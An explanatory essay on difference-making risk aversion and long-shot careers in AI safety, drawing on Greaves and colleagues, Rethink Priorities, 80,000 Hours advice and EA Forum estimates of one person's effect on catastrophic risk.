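# Difference-making risk aversion and long-shot careers in AI safety

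## What is difference-making risk aversion, and is it a mistake?

Difference-making risk aversion is a preference for a surer but smaller personal contribution over a riskier one with equal or higher expected value. It affects how people give to charity and choose careers. It is particularly relevant to AI safety, the research and policy work that aims to stop advanced AI from causing a catastrophe.

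Suppose someone has two job offers. At a health charity, she would almost certainly do a modest amount of good by saving some children's lives over the years. The other job is a long-shot career in AI safety, meaning that she would probably change nothing but would have a small chance of changing a great deal. The catastrophe she would be working to prevent may not be coming, and if it is, her work may not be what stops it.

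Much of the public argument about her choice comes from 80,000 Hours and the EA Forum. 80,000 Hours is a charity that advises people on how to do good with their careers and produces a podcast on the same theme. The EA Forum is a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money and then do it.

### Two things to be averse to

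The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. In an invented example, the health job saves 100 lives for certain, and the AI safety job has a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe that would kill 100 million people. The health job then has an expected value of 100 lives, and the AI safety job 1,000.

That 1 in 100,000 is her probability of making the difference, meaning the probability that her work averts a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. It is different from the baseline risk, which is the probability that the catastrophe happens if she does nothing about it. The baseline risk could be 10% even if her probability of making the difference is tiny.

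A person is risk averse about some quantity if she prefers a certain amount of it to a gamble with the same average, for example $100 in hand to a coin flip between $50 and $150. A common way to model this is to count each extra unit for less than the one before, as a square root does. If she takes the square root of the lives she herself saves, the health job scores 10 and the AI safety job scores 10,000 divided by 100,000, or 0.1. The health job therefore scores 100 times higher, even though the AI safety job saves ten times as many lives in expectation.

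Risk aversion about outcomes, by contrast, means giving extra weight to avoiding bad states of the world, whoever causes or prevents them. To someone with this attitude, the gamble that matters is the 10% baseline risk, which everyone already faces. The AI safety job lowers that risk to 9.999%, and the health job does not change it. Giving extra weight to the worst states therefore favours the AI safety job.

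Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues drew this distinction in *On the desire to make a difference* (2022) to explain a pattern they often saw among donors. In their example, Evie has $1,000 to give away. She is convinced that preventing human extinction is so valuable that work on it has the highest expected value, even though she thinks the chance that her $1,000 will prevent extinction is perhaps one in a trillion trillion. A global health charity would very probably do some modest good with the money. Many people in Evie's position accept the expected-value argument but still choose global health, and when pressed they say that work on extinction is too risky. Greaves used AI safety as the long shot in this example when she presented the work in a talk of the same title.

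The explanation only works if the risk is in the difference Evie makes. Her chance of making a difference is minuscule, though extinction may be quite likely. Greaves and her co-authors caution that risk aversion about outcomes can, in general, count for or against reducing catastrophic risks. If humanity survives, its future could contain terrible things, so someone who fears those most might see survival as a gamble. But someone who says "my career would probably be wasted" is worried about their own impact rather than humanity's future.

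It is unclear how common the aversion is, because the philosophers' evidence for it is anecdotal. Yeo, in *Eliciting and Assessing our Moral Risk Preferences*, studied a related question by asking people to choose between rescuing more people with a lower chance of success and fewer people with a higher one. Their preferences varied a lot, so it would be wrong to assume that everyone's moral instinct is to be cautious.

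### The case against: Swap and sweeten

Greaves and her co-authors define the difference a person makes as how good the world is if she acts minus how good it would have been had she done nothing. They use an example to distinguish this from direct causal impact. A child is in danger of drowning, and there is room for only one rescuer. Abdullah would do the rescue better, but Jacinta jumps in first because she wants to be the one who helps. She has plenty of direct causal impact, but her stepping in doesn't make the child better off.

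Wanting to make a difference, measured that way, is often harmless. The value of the world if she does nothing is the same whichever option she is assessing, so subtracting it from the value of each option doesn't change their ranking by expected value. If she maximises the expected difference she makes, she will therefore make the same choices as if she maximised the expected goodness of the world. Problems arise when she applies risk aversion after the subtraction.

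The authors show this with a case called Swap and sweeten. A fair coin flip determines how good the world will be, and x is a positive amount.

| Option | World if heads | World if tails | Her difference if heads | Her difference if tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | – | – |
| A | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 20 + x | 0 | 20 + x |

In terms of the state of the world, option A gives an even chance of 10 or 20. Swapping its heads and tails results changes nothing of moral importance, because 10 and 20 are still equally likely. Increasing the better result by x then gives option B, so anyone who cares only about how the world goes should prefer B.

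B's advantage is called stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of goodness, and more likely to reach some level. Both options are certain to reach 10 and have a one-half chance of reaching 20, but only B can reach 20 + x.

The difference-making columns show that A is sure to make a difference of 10, while B has an even chance of making none. If x were zero, B's difference would have the same average as A's but a wider spread, so a risk-averse person would strictly prefer A. As long as her preferences do not jump suddenly, she will still prefer A when x is slightly above zero, even though B then dominates A.

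How large x can get before she stops preferring A depends on how averse she is. With square-root utility, A is worth √10, or about 3.16, and B is worth half of √(20 + x), so she prefers A whenever x is below 20. (A footnote in the 2022 working paper puts the condition at x below 2.5, which is much stricter than the table requires.) If x is 19, option A gives an even chance of 10 or 20 and option B gives an even chance of 10 or 39, but she still picks A.

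Her mistake, if it is one, is ignoring what the world would be like without her. B does good if the coin lands tails, when the world would otherwise be at zero. If it lands heads, she makes no difference, but the world is at 10 anyway. Similarly, in many of the cases where AI safety work turns out to have been unnecessary, the reason is that no catastrophe was coming, which is good even if it disappoints someone who hoped to make a difference.

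Greaves and her co-authors describe a related case in which the agent's preference is plainly perverse. Jon can help after a landslide. If it is severe, he will save six people and fourteen will still die. If it is mild, he will save two and one will die. Jon hopes for the severe landslide because he would save more people. They compare him with a patient who hopes for a serious illness so that treatment will add more years to their life. Jon's preference does no damage because he cannot choose how severe the landslide is, but difference-making risk aversion does affect what people choose.

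The paper also argues that several people with this aversion can together produce a worse outcome than they could have produced by choosing differently. The journal version, *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, 2024), keeps both objections.

### How far the argument reaches

Greaves and her co-authors argue that difference-making risk aversion cannot be an expression of pure benevolence, which they define as preferring one thing to another exactly when it is better. This is a narrower claim than that the aversion is wrong, because they do not assume that benevolence is all that matters morally. They also grant, for the sake of argument, that there is a clear fact about what "doing nothing" would be.

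Someone who takes the health job has not necessarily chosen a dominated option. In the invented numbers above, the health job gives a 90% chance of a world with no catastrophe and 100 extra lives saved, a level of value that the AI safety job cannot reach. The AI safety job gives a higher chance of a world with no catastrophe, 90.001% against 90%. Each job is more likely than the other to reach some level of value, so neither dominates. Swap and sweeten shows that her rule is faulty, but a faulty rule can still give an acceptable answer in a particular case. However, if the rest of the world could turn out vastly better or worse than expected, a small certain gain barely changes the chance of reaching any given level, and the option with the higher expected value can come to dominate.

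She might answer that she objects to unknown odds rather than long ones. A health charity can draw on trials, whereas nobody can run a trial of preventing an AI catastrophe. Philosophers and economists call a preference for bets with known probabilities ambiguity aversion. An ambiguity-averse person would, for example, rather bet on a draw from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on a draw from an urn whose mix is unknown. Swap and sweeten does not count against this attitude, because a person can be averse to ambiguity in the difference she makes without choosing a stochastically dominated option. But ambiguity aversion, too, supports the health job only if it concerns the difference she makes, rather than the state of the world. The size of the baseline risk is already highly ambiguous, and there is no particular reason to think that working to reduce it makes the state of the world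 more ambiguous.

### The appeal to a meaningful life

If the preference is not benevolent, it may come from a desire for a meaningful life, as Greaves and her co-authors suggest it does for many people. Someone who keeps hundreds of children alive by funding malaria nets has done something significant with her life, but if she gives up income and comfort for work that turns out to change nothing, she may feel that the sacrifice was wasted. On this view, meaning depends on what actually happened, so it makes sense to want to be sure of making a difference.

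They reply that the people most likely to say this will find it hard to defend. Such people were trying to lead benevolent lives, and they expected benevolence to make those lives meaningful. Once such a person accepts that her preference conflicts with benevolence, she can hardly claim that acting on it makes her life more meaningful than acting benevolently would. The paper calls the result a "semi-egoistic halfway house".

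That argument works well against someone who took up AI safety because she wants fewer people to die, but much less well against someone who would simply find it satisfying to see patients recover. The second person has a reason to choose the health job, much as she might have a reason to live near her family, and she need not claim that the job does the most good.

A more ambitious defence holds that actually causing something good has moral value of its own. People commonly judge a drunk driver who hits a child more harshly than one who was equally reckless but got home safely. If results matter to blame, perhaps they matter to credit too, and a cautious person could reasonably want to be sure of earning some. This defence at least explains why the aversion feels like a moral attitude. It is less convincing as advice, because people in danger gain nothing from the credit their rescuer earns.

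### How much aversion does it take?

Laura Duffy's *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* quantifies the disagreement. It was published by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares ways of doing good. Duffy modelled the value of giving $1,000 to various hypothetical projects under several attitudes to risk. Two of the projects aim to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. The riskier one has a higher expected value than the more cautious one, but it is less likely to have any effect, and that effect is less certain to be good. The scores below count orders of magnitude, so 3 means at least 1,000 units of value and −5 means a loss of more than 100,000. They are best compared down each column.

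| Project | Expected value | Averse about own difference, counting only catastrophes averted | Averse about own difference, counting changes in risk | Averse about outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskier existential-risk project | 5 | −5 | −5 | 4 |
| Cautious existential-risk project | 4 | −3 | 4 | 3 |
| Cage-free campaigns for hens | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

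A little aversion is enough to produce the negative scores. Given a choice between saving 10 people for certain and a gamble that might save 1,000, a risk-neutral person takes the gamble once its chance of success passes 1%. Under one of the difference-making models that Rethink Priorities used, someone who requires a 3% chance would reject every existential-risk project in the study.

The two middle columns give the cautious project different scores because they define making a difference in different ways. In one, a project makes a difference only if it averts a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. In the other, lowering the probability of a catastrophe itself counts, and the model gives extra weight to pessimistic estimates of how far the project lowers it. A researcher who is confident that her work makes disaster slightly less likely can therefore be quite averse to making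 no difference and still choose AI safety, if she counts reducing risk as a difference. The table shows the model's higher setting for this kind of aversion. At the lower setting, even the riskier project scores 3.

Difference-making risk aversion also affects choices within global health. A campaign for road safety laws with a roughly 24% chance of success had about the same expected value as the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets. Low to moderate levels of this aversion cut the campaign's value relative to the foundation's by at least half.

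The figures deserve limited trust. Many of the inputs are guesses, and the existential-risk scores in the table assume that the benefits last between 10,000 and 100,000 years. The models also describe small donations made at a single moment, which differ considerably from a career. Still, they show how sensitive the ranking is to fairly mild risk aversion.

### Backfire, inaction and possible repairs

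Negative scores come only from backfire risk, the chance that work meant to help makes things worse. Someone who is averse to risk in the difference she makes gives that chance extra weight, which leads to a problem that isn't specific to AI.

Almost any action has unforeseen effects. Suppose there is an even chance of a tornado somewhere if she stays at home, and also an even chance if she goes out, but going out leads to a tornado only in the circumstances where staying at home would not. The prospects for the world are the same either way. But going out might cause a tornado or prevent one, and she stays at home because she gives the harm more weight than the equal benefit. With enough side effects like this, some of them larger than the good she intends, she may never act at all. The health job has the same problem, since saving lives also has long-run consequences that nobody can foresee.

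The special status of "doing nothing" is awkward for another reason: it is not obvious what doing nothing would be for someone choosing a career. It could mean not working, staying in her present job, or taking whichever offer she was already leaning towards. Suppose she must choose between saving one life for certain and a one-in-a-million chance of saving a million, which have the same expected value. If she is averse to difference-making risk, she will stick with whichever option is her default. When the default is the certain option, switching to the gamble almost always saves one fewer life. When the default is the gamble, switching to the certain option carries a one-in-a-million chance of saving 999,999 fewer lives.

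The view can be repaired, but with drawbacks. One repair gives diminishing weight to large harms as well as large benefits, so backfire risks no longer overwhelm everything else and small certain gains keep much of their appeal. Another orders each option's possible results from worst to best, then compares the worst result of acting with the worst result of not acting, and so on. In Swap and sweeten, doing nothing becomes 0 and 10, A becomes 10 and 20, and B becomes 10 and 20 + x. B now ranks highest, as it should. But this repair no longer measures the difference she would make in any actual turn of events, which is what she cared about.

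A third repair treats each available option as the default in turn and combines the results. This privileges no option, but it can make the choice between two jobs depend on whether a third is available. It may also favor the long shot, which the cautious person wanted to avoid. If her dislike of losses grows steeply with their size, a small chance of failing to save a million lives can count for more than the near certainty of failing to save one.

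## What does 80,000 Hours advise about long-shot careers?

80,000 Hours advises people who want to do good to aim for careers that could go extremely well, even if those careers will probably disappoint, provided failure would not seriously harm the person or the world. 80,000 Hours' *Be more ambitious* sums this up as "limit downsides, then target upsides".

80,000 Hours advises the reader to start with a list of long-term career paths. For each path, she estimates how much good she would do in an "upside scenario", roughly the best 5% or 10% of possible outcomes. She then considers what would happen if each path went badly, and changes or drops any that could seriously harm her or others. Of the paths that remain, she should seriously consider the one with the best upside scenario, and she should have a backup plan before she starts. When Bill Gates made the seemingly reckless choice to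 drop out of Harvard and start Microsoft, for example, he had made sure that he could go back.

She can follow this procedure without knowing the odds, which makes it easy to use but unreliable for very long shots. Consider again the health job that saves 100 lives for certain and the AI safety job with a 1 in 100,000 chance of saving 100 million. The AI safety job saves an average of 10,000 lives across its best 10% of outcomes, but in almost all of those outcomes she saves nobody. Which job has the better upside scenario therefore depends on whether she pictures the average or the typical outcome within that 10%. For odds this long, she would do better to compare expected values directly.

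### Wanting to have done "some" good

People who seek advice from 80,000 Hours often want to feel confident that they will do "some" good, rather than bet on a small chance of doing much more. The charity finds this understandable, because knowing that you have achieved something is satisfying. But it thinks the preference could be a big mistake for anyone who aims to help people rather than to feel satisfied.

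Its example is a choice between a 10% chance of saving 200 lives and a 90% chance of saving 10. The first saves 20 lives in expectation and the second saves 9. Someone who maximizes the expected square root of the number of lives she herself saves would choose the second, because it scores about 2.8 and the first scores about 1.4.

80,000 Hours gives four reasons to prefer the long shot. The first is that helping people does not have diminishing value, whereas most personal goods do. Ten new friends are not twice as good as five, and most people would rather have $10 million for certain than a 20% chance of $100 million. But saving one life does not make saving another less valuable. This is a good argument against treating lives like dollars, but it doesn't fully answer the advisee, who might agree that 200 lives matter twenty times as much as 10 and still hate the thought of ending her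 career having saved no one. To answer her, one also has to argue that it makes no difference to the people in danger who saves them.

The second reason is that results are very uneven. In fields such as research and entrepreneurship, the most successful people often account for a large share of the total impact. Much of the expected value of entering such a field therefore comes from the small chance of being one of them. 80,000 Hours even says it can sometimes be best to act as if the best scenario will happen and more or less ignore the others.

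The third is that aiming high teaches you more. You may find you can do something you thought was beyond you, and if you can't, you can probably switch to something else "without great costs".

Finally, 80,000 Hours thinks that other people avoid long shots, which leaves less competition for those who take them. It describes an official who funds programmes with a 10% chance of an amazing result. After five failures the official will probably be out of a job, even though five failures in a row are more likely than not. The charity also cites a study in which the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a relatively risk-tolerant funder of medical research, seemed to get better results than the more conservative US National Institutes of Health. Both examples concern funders, so they are much weaker evidence about how many people apply for a particular kind of job.

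### Where 80,000 Hours remains cautious

80,000 Hours does not recommend taking every gamble with a higher expected value. Money is one exception, because the best uses for it run out. The charity thinks it reasonable to give up a certain $2 million in donations for a 20% chance of $20 million, but is doubtful about giving up a certain $2 billion for a 20% chance of $10 billion. This contrast shows less than it seems to, because the first gamble doubles the expected sum while the second leaves it unchanged, so even slight risk aversion would be enough reason to refuse the second.

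80,000 Hours' *Expected value* gives a more general rule. A donor should be close to risk neutral about money only if she is small compared with her cause's other funders and her luck is independent of theirs. If they all hold the same shares, a crash reduces all of their funding at once.

A person's own welfare is another exception. People should not take a path that could leave them unable to support their dependents. They also have altruistic reasons to protect their health, savings and reputation, because they need these to try again.

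80,000 Hours is most cautious about harm to the world. It recommends avoiding projects that might have a big negative impact, and it doesn't generally endorse doing harm in a career even when the expected value is positive. Good intentions don't ensure that a project avoids harm. In EconTalk's *Making your 80,000 hours count* (2026), the charity's co-founder Benjamin Todd gave the example of Scared Straight. This American programme took young offenders to see prisons to frighten them away from crime. Participants committed fewer crimes afterwards, but crime fell further in a control group that had not taken part, so the programme was making things worse.

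This exception could rule out some prominent AI safety jobs. Todd discussed the problem in The Cognitive Revolution's May 2026 podcast *Your Biggest Lever*. He considers the leading AI companies some of the best places in the world for technical safety research, but accepts that working there may speed up AI and so bring the danger closer. He also warns that people who conclude that their most useful job is at a famous company that pays well should question their motives, because the conclusion is very convenient.

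80,000 Hours would also refuse some bets even if it knew the exact odds. Suppose a bet has a 51% chance of doubling the value of the world's future and a 49% chance of destroying the world. Taking it would raise the future's expected value by 2%, so a strict maximiser would accept. Taking it ten times in a row would raise the expected value by about 22%, but the world would have only about a 0.1% chance of surviving. 80,000 Hours says it would never take the bet, but admits that the alternatives to expected value have their own paradoxes, some of which involve tiny probabilities.

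Someone can refuse that bet and still choose a long-shot career. The bet puts the whole world at risk, whereas an AI safety career that achieves nothing leaves the world as it was. If she refuses the bet because she is averse to terrible outcomes, that aversion is, if anything, a reason to work on preventing them.

### Applying the advice to AI

*Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, 80,000 Hours' 2025 guide to the danger that AI systems could take control from humans, considers the objection that the problem may be too hard to solve. 80,000 Hours is more optimistic, but it adds that the stakes could justify a far larger workforce even if success is unlikely. It argues that you would have to think the danger was extremely difficult to reduce to prefer leaving it alone.

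The charity estimates that a few thousand people work on major AI risks, about as many as work for one environmental organisation, the Nature Conservancy. Todd estimated on The Cognitive Revolution that 1,000 or 2,000 people work full time on loss of control, while between 100,000 and a million work to make AI more capable. An additional person is likely to contribute more to a problem that so few people work on than she would in a crowded field.

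80,000 Hours also points out that Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two well-known critics of the case for worry, still put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at around 1%. It argues that if a plane had a 1% chance of crashing, you would want people to work on making it safer. This argument from the baseline risk shows that somebody should do the work, but a particular applicant also needs to know how much the work would improve if she joined, and she can't learn that from the size of the risk.

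### Todd's advice in 2026

Todd's recent interviews deal more directly with what to do when time may be short and the first attempt fails. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in May 2026, he described three scenarios. In one, companies automate AI research within a couple of years, and progress then speeds up dramatically as AI systems design better AI systems. In another, bottlenecks delay this until the early 2030s. In the slowest, progress stalls, potentially for several decades.

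Some people argue for planning as if the fastest scenario were true, because the world would be least prepared for it and each person's work would matter more. Todd thinks younger people should often gamble on the middle scenario. Someone who has spent ten years rising through government might help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate, although the opportunity may have passed by then. People with established careers have less to gain from waiting and can focus on the fastest scenario.

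He told The Cognitive Revolution that everyone should plan over at least five or ten years, and he is not telling people to skip their training. A year spent becoming 20% more productive makes up for the lost time in about five years, so it is worth doing even on a fairly short horizon.

Todd also suggests a simpler way to choose, which is to shortlist options that could plausibly have a large impact and then pick the one you would be best at. This is probably safer than picking the path with the best upside scenario. Being good at a job raises the chance of success, which a comparison of upsides alone leaves out.

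Todd told 80,000 Hours that many AI safety jobs are "very competitive". Someone who gets no offers can spend a year or two learning a useful skill elsewhere, or can stay in her present job and help by donating, explaining the risks to others or building political support. His book recommends having a plan A, some nearby alternatives as plan B, and a plan Z, which he described on the SuperDataScience podcast as the backup for when everything goes wrong. On EconTalk he described a career as a series of next steps rather than a single decision. If she sees her career this way, a failed application is a setback in one step, which is easier to accept than the thought of having wasted her life.

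The safe alternative may also achieve less than people imagine. Todd estimates that a typical doctor in Britain saves about one life for every ten years of work. Rich countries already have many doctors, and if one student turns down a place at medical school, another takes it. Todd says the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten, but it suggests that someone who picks medicine over a long shot to be sure of making a difference may be overestimating how much good a doctor does.

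He also recognises the emotional side of the problem. Zershaaneh Qureshi, the interviewer on the charity's podcast, quotes him as saying that he feels "a bit less stressed" if he is doing his part, even though nobody can guarantee that things will go well.

### Overconfidence, discouragement and money

80,000 Hours lists several objections to its own advice, including regression to the mean. If someone makes rough estimates for ten careers and picks the one that looks best, she has probably picked one that she overestimated, and a closer look will tend to lower her estimate.

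Overconfidence makes this worse. The article opens with a survey in which more than 75% of basketball players in the top division of American college sport expected to turn professional, but only 2% did, so they overestimated their chances by a factor of more than 37. A far smaller error would change which option is better in the charity's own example. If the true chance of saving 200 lives is below 4.5% rather than 10%, the 90% chance of saving 10 has the higher expected value.

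80,000 Hours says the right advice depends on the person. It advises overconfident people to make more realistic plans and underconfident people to aim higher. It has the impression that underconfidence is the more common mistake among people who want to do good. Readers who don't know which group they belong to will need external evidence, such as the results of a few applications.

80,000 Hours concedes more to the worry about motivation. Some people find ambitious goals exciting, while others work better when they are confident of doing some good. Anyone who aims high is also more likely to look back on a career that achieved little. Someone who would lose heart and work badly in a long-shot job is less likely to succeed in it, so even a strict maximiser should take her temperament into account. 80,000 Hours also warns that new power may corrupt people who do succeed, especially in finance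 or politics.

80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers* collects the views of people with impressive careers on how cautious talented young people should be. Most think talented young people are too cautious. One interviewee describes work with a 1 in 20 chance of a huge impact, where "19 times out of 20 you're just wasting your time". They don't find this appealing, so they expect too few people to do it.

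Others disagree, or agree only for some people. One says that risky careers frighten working-class people who have nothing to fall back on, so the effective altruism community loses talented people. Another tells law graduates who want to influence government to start with a mainstream job, because they will need the credibility. A third advises academics to be careful about leaving, since returning is hard. A fourth has seen people quit good jobs for start-ups that collapsed two years later, and they could not go back to their old careers.

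The dissenters cast doubt on the idea that you can usually switch without losing much, at least outside a few fortunate groups. One of the optimists recommends taking huge risks after college and then resetting at a top American law or business school, a backup plan most people don't have. The charity's choice of interviewees is also a problem, because they are successful people and were unlikely to include anyone whose gamble ruined their prospects. Todd complained on EconTalk that much career advice consists of stories about such successful people.

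### What failure costs Alice

MacKinlay (2025) tried to count those costs in *Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone*, posted on the EA Forum in October 2025. The post models the choice facing Alice, a fictional software engineer in her mid-thirties who gives about 10% of her income to charity. She has saved enough to take six months off and look for a job at an existing AI safety organisation. If she fails, she goes back to her old job.

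The model has five main inputs:

- p is the chance that any one application succeeds.
- n is the number of suitable openings per year.
- G is how much better the new job would be than the old one each year, counting her pay, her donations and the good she does at work, all in dollars.
- c is the yearly cost of the search, including lost pay and career progress.
- r is the discount rate, which reduces the value of later benefits.

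A gain of G every year is worth G/r today, and Alice can expect n × p successful applications per year of searching. The expected value of the attempt is

D × (n × p × G/r − c),

where D is the time she can expect to spend searching, discounted at the same rate. Since D is always positive, the attempt is worthwhile only if the part in brackets is positive, which means that p must be greater than (c × r)/(n × G). The length of her savings runway doesn't affect this threshold. Longer savings let her gain or lose more, but they cannot turn a bad gamble into a good one.

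A failed six-month attempt costs Alice $25,000, so c is $50,000 a year. Suppose there are 24 openings a year, G is $20,000 and r is one-third. Each application then needs at least a 3.5% chance of success. At exactly that rate, she has about a 34% chance of finding a job within the six months. An attempt can therefore be reasonable even if it fails about two times in three. MacKinlay also concludes that Alice can break even when she is more likely to fail than to succeed.

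The required success rate depends heavily on the discount rate, which MacKinlay suggests basing on how many years the benefits will last, for example the time until AI matches human abilities. A discount rate of one-third corresponds to three years. With ten years, and everything else the same, the required success rate falls to about 1%. People who expect AI to advance very quickly often feel the most urgency to change careers, but they also have less time to make up for what they lose by switching.

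So far the model counts all the good done in Alice's new job as her impact. But if she had not applied, the employer would have hired someone else. When candidates are all fairly similar, that person would have done nearly as well, and the extra good Alice does would not make up for her financial loss, which MacKinlay puts at $78,000. When a few candidates are far better than the rest, getting hired from a large pool suggests she may be one of them, and the move can be worthwhile. Nobody has measured which of these cases describes hiring in AI safety.

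MacKinlay also argues that the field can attract too many applicants. Each failed attempt loses the donations that the applicant would otherwise have made, and the organisations that encourage people to apply bear neither this loss nor the applicant's own. In one version of the model with a few exceptional candidates, the best number of applicants for the field is about 30,000, but more than 400,000 would find it worthwhile to apply. These numbers are far too large for a field of a few thousand people, but they illustrate how advice that is sound for each applicant could be wasteful overall.

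None of this depends on difference-making risk aversion, because the model leaves risk aversion out. Alice could be willing to fail and still conclude that she would do more good by staying where she is. MacKinlay is less convincing in saying that Alice could instead donate the cost of the attempt and have a "guaranteed" positive impact. Donating to an AI safety organisation avoids the risk of not getting a job, but that organisation's work may also make no difference.

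The model also makes the generous assumptions that Alice can get her old job back and that her applications are independent. She may not get the job back, and someone who is a poor fit for one AI safety job is probably a poor fit for the next. But people early in their careers give up less by trying, so the gamble is more attractive for them.

### How likely is an offer?

Alice most needs to know p, and MacKinlay complains that career advisers rarely give people the data to estimate it. Most available figures are for training programmes. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications to MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, and that its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's. Harvard admits around 4% of applicants. Getting a training place is different from getting a job, and people who complete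 the programme may have much better odds afterwards, but this path is not neglected. The claim that long shots face less competition may still hold for someone founding a new organisation.

MacKinlay wants employers to publish how many people apply, reach an interview and receive an offer for each type of role, and wants advisers to record how well they predict who will succeed. Until they do, applicants can look for evidence that is easier to get. Alice could apply for a few jobs before she resigns, or ask a funder for a grant to cover the time off. If the funder declines, MacKinlay advises keeping the old job.

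## Is an AI safety career a Pascalian bet?

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in which a tiny chance of an enormous payoff seems to oblige you to pay a stranger. In the version in Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, the stranger asks for your wallet, which contains $1, and promises to give you $1 billion tomorrow. If you think there is even a 1 in 500 million chance that he is telling the truth, his promise has an expected value of $2, and accepting it costs you $1. If you trust him less than that, he can promise more. Bigger promises may be less believable, but your trust would have to fall at least as fast as the promise grows to keep the expected value from rising.

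A Pascalian bet is named after Pascal's wager, the 17th-century argument that even a small chance of eternal bliss is reason enough to believe in God. Critics of AI safety work say that its supporters reason the same way, and some arguments for the work do resemble the wager. The philosopher Nick Bostrom once calculated that, given a 1% chance of an enormous future population, lowering the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth more than saving a billion people today. Anyone who relied on that calculation could justify almost any project that might conceivably lower the risk.

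### Why a high baseline risk is not enough

People often reply that an AI catastrophe is not improbable. Many who work in AI safety put the chance of human extinction at 10%, 20% or 50%, and even a sceptic might say 1%. People reason about chances of that size all the time. For example, about 1% of people have coeliac disease, and it is reasonable for doctors to test for it.

This reply confuses the baseline risk with the probability that one person makes the difference. A thought experiment posted on the EA Forum and LessWrong in 2026 illustrates the mistake. At the end of time, God will flip a fair coin and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads or to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in a dark alley offers to make it land heads in exchange for your wallet. You think the chance that he can do this is absurdly small, but he points out that the number of people affected is even more absurdly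 large. When you object that this sounds like Pascal's mugging, he says it can't be, because the chance of everyone going to hell is 50%.

His answer obviously gives you no reason to pay him. The baseline risk is high, but paying him almost certainly won't change it. The same would be true if the stranger offered to deflect an asteroid that has an even chance of hitting the Earth, so the theology isn't essential.

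The reply works better when the question is what a government should do. If the risk is high, a government with the power to regulate AI companies could plausibly reduce it substantially, but an individual can't assume that she could.

Bostrom's calculation depends on the chance that humanity will have an enormous future, which a high risk of extinction makes less likely. Someone who objects to staking everything on septillions of hypothetical people therefore has no reason to be reassured when she hears that the risk is 50%, though an argument that counts only people alive today might reassure her.

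The philosopher who devised the coin story still thinks that AI safety work passes the test, because an individual's chance of making the difference is high enough. The outcome is still undecided, and most readers are no more than about four steps from presidents and the heads of AI companies, whom they can influence through the people in between. This is a good reason to think the chance is far higher than the mugger's, but it doesn't show how high it is, because nearly everyone is a few steps from a president and most people have very little effect on what presidents do.

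### Putting a number on it

One reader of the story asked for an actual estimate that accounted for everyone else working on the problem. The reader also asked how high the probability would have to be to justify a whole career, rather than an easy precaution like wearing a seat belt.

Suppose, as an illustration, that 10,000 people work on AI safety and together lower the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. On average, each of them lowers it by one in a million. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive today, each person saves 8,000 lives in expectation, not counting future generations. At $4,000 per life saved, a figure often used for the Against Malaria Foundation, someone would have to donate $32 million to do as much good.

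Other people have reached very different figures. An early estimate on the EA Forum assumed a 10% chance that humanity would create superintelligence within a century and a 30% chance that earlier and harder work could solve the safety problem. It also assumed that a team of five, working for their whole careers, would supply 1% of that solution. Multiplying the three gives 0.03% for the team, or 60 in a million for each member. But at the time, five people would have increased the total effort by about a fifth. The field now employs thousands, so five more people make much less difference.

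A later spreadsheet on the forum let readers enter their own beliefs about when advanced AI would arrive, how likely it was to go wrong, and whether researchers could prevent disaster. It divided the researchers' chance of success by the expected number of researchers. Its author found that the work looked unimportant only under an unusual combination of confident beliefs, such as that the field would be well staffed but very unlikely to help, and that humanity would probably die out soon anyway.

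A commenter pointed out that this division gives the average effect of a researcher, whereas someone choosing a career needs to know the effect of adding one more. If 1,000 researchers have a certain chance of averting disaster, 500 would probably have much more than half that chance, because the first researchers take on the most promising work. The commenter suggested assuming that each doubling of total effort removes a fixed share of the remaining risk, perhaps 5% or 10%. Suppose the baseline risk is 10% and the field grows from 2,000 people to 4,000. The risk then falls by 0.5 to 1 percentage points, so each newcomer lowers it by an average of 2.5 to 5 in a million.

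A more pessimistic writer accepted, for the sake of argument, a 6% risk and the existence of measures that would cut it by a tenth. The writer then assumed a 10% chance of identifying those measures and a 10% chance of carrying them out, but thought both figures too generous. Even on these assumptions, the whole effort lowers the risk by only 60 in a million, or 6 in a billion per person if 10,000 people contribute.

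| Estimate | Each person's effect on the risk | Expected lives saved per person |
|---|---|---|
| Early five-person team | 60 in a million | 480,000 |
| Field doubles from 2,000 to 4,000 | 2.5 to 5 in a million | 20,000 to 40,000 |
| 10,000 people, one percentage point | 1 in a million | 8,000 |
| Pessimist's figures, 10,000 people | 6 in a billion | 48 |

The highest figure is 10,000 times the lowest, mostly because of different guesses about whether the problem is solvable. A critic of the pessimistic estimate objected that splitting a claim into steps and assigning each a modest-sounding probability can produce almost any answer. The same objection applies to the optimistic estimates. But the range matters a great deal to someone choosing a job. To match 48 lives, she would need to give the Against Malaria Foundation $192,000, which a well-paid engineer could do over a career. On those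 figures, she could reject AI safety without arguing that it is a Pascalian bet.

All these figures are averages, and a few people probably account for most of the field's impact. The spreadsheet's author argued that a newcomer who doesn't know where she will fall should expect the average, even though the typical researcher achieves less. But newcomers often have some idea where they will fall. Someone with published research and a place on a leading PhD programme can reasonably expect to do better than average, and someone who struggles in her first few years should lower her estimate.

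### Where does "Pascalian" begin?

Another writer on the EA Forum proposed one in a million as a conservative threshold. On this view, a chance at least that high is not Pascalian, because people routinely and sensibly act on chances that small. The writer left open whether different rules apply to much smaller chances, such as one in 10^60.

Aviation is the clearest example. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Pilots still practise for engine failure and plan for it before each take-off. A pilot who skipped the training would probably never have a crash as a result, so each precaution has only a tiny chance of preventing one. Yet people admire pilots who take these precautions seriously and don't consider them victims of Pascal's mugging.

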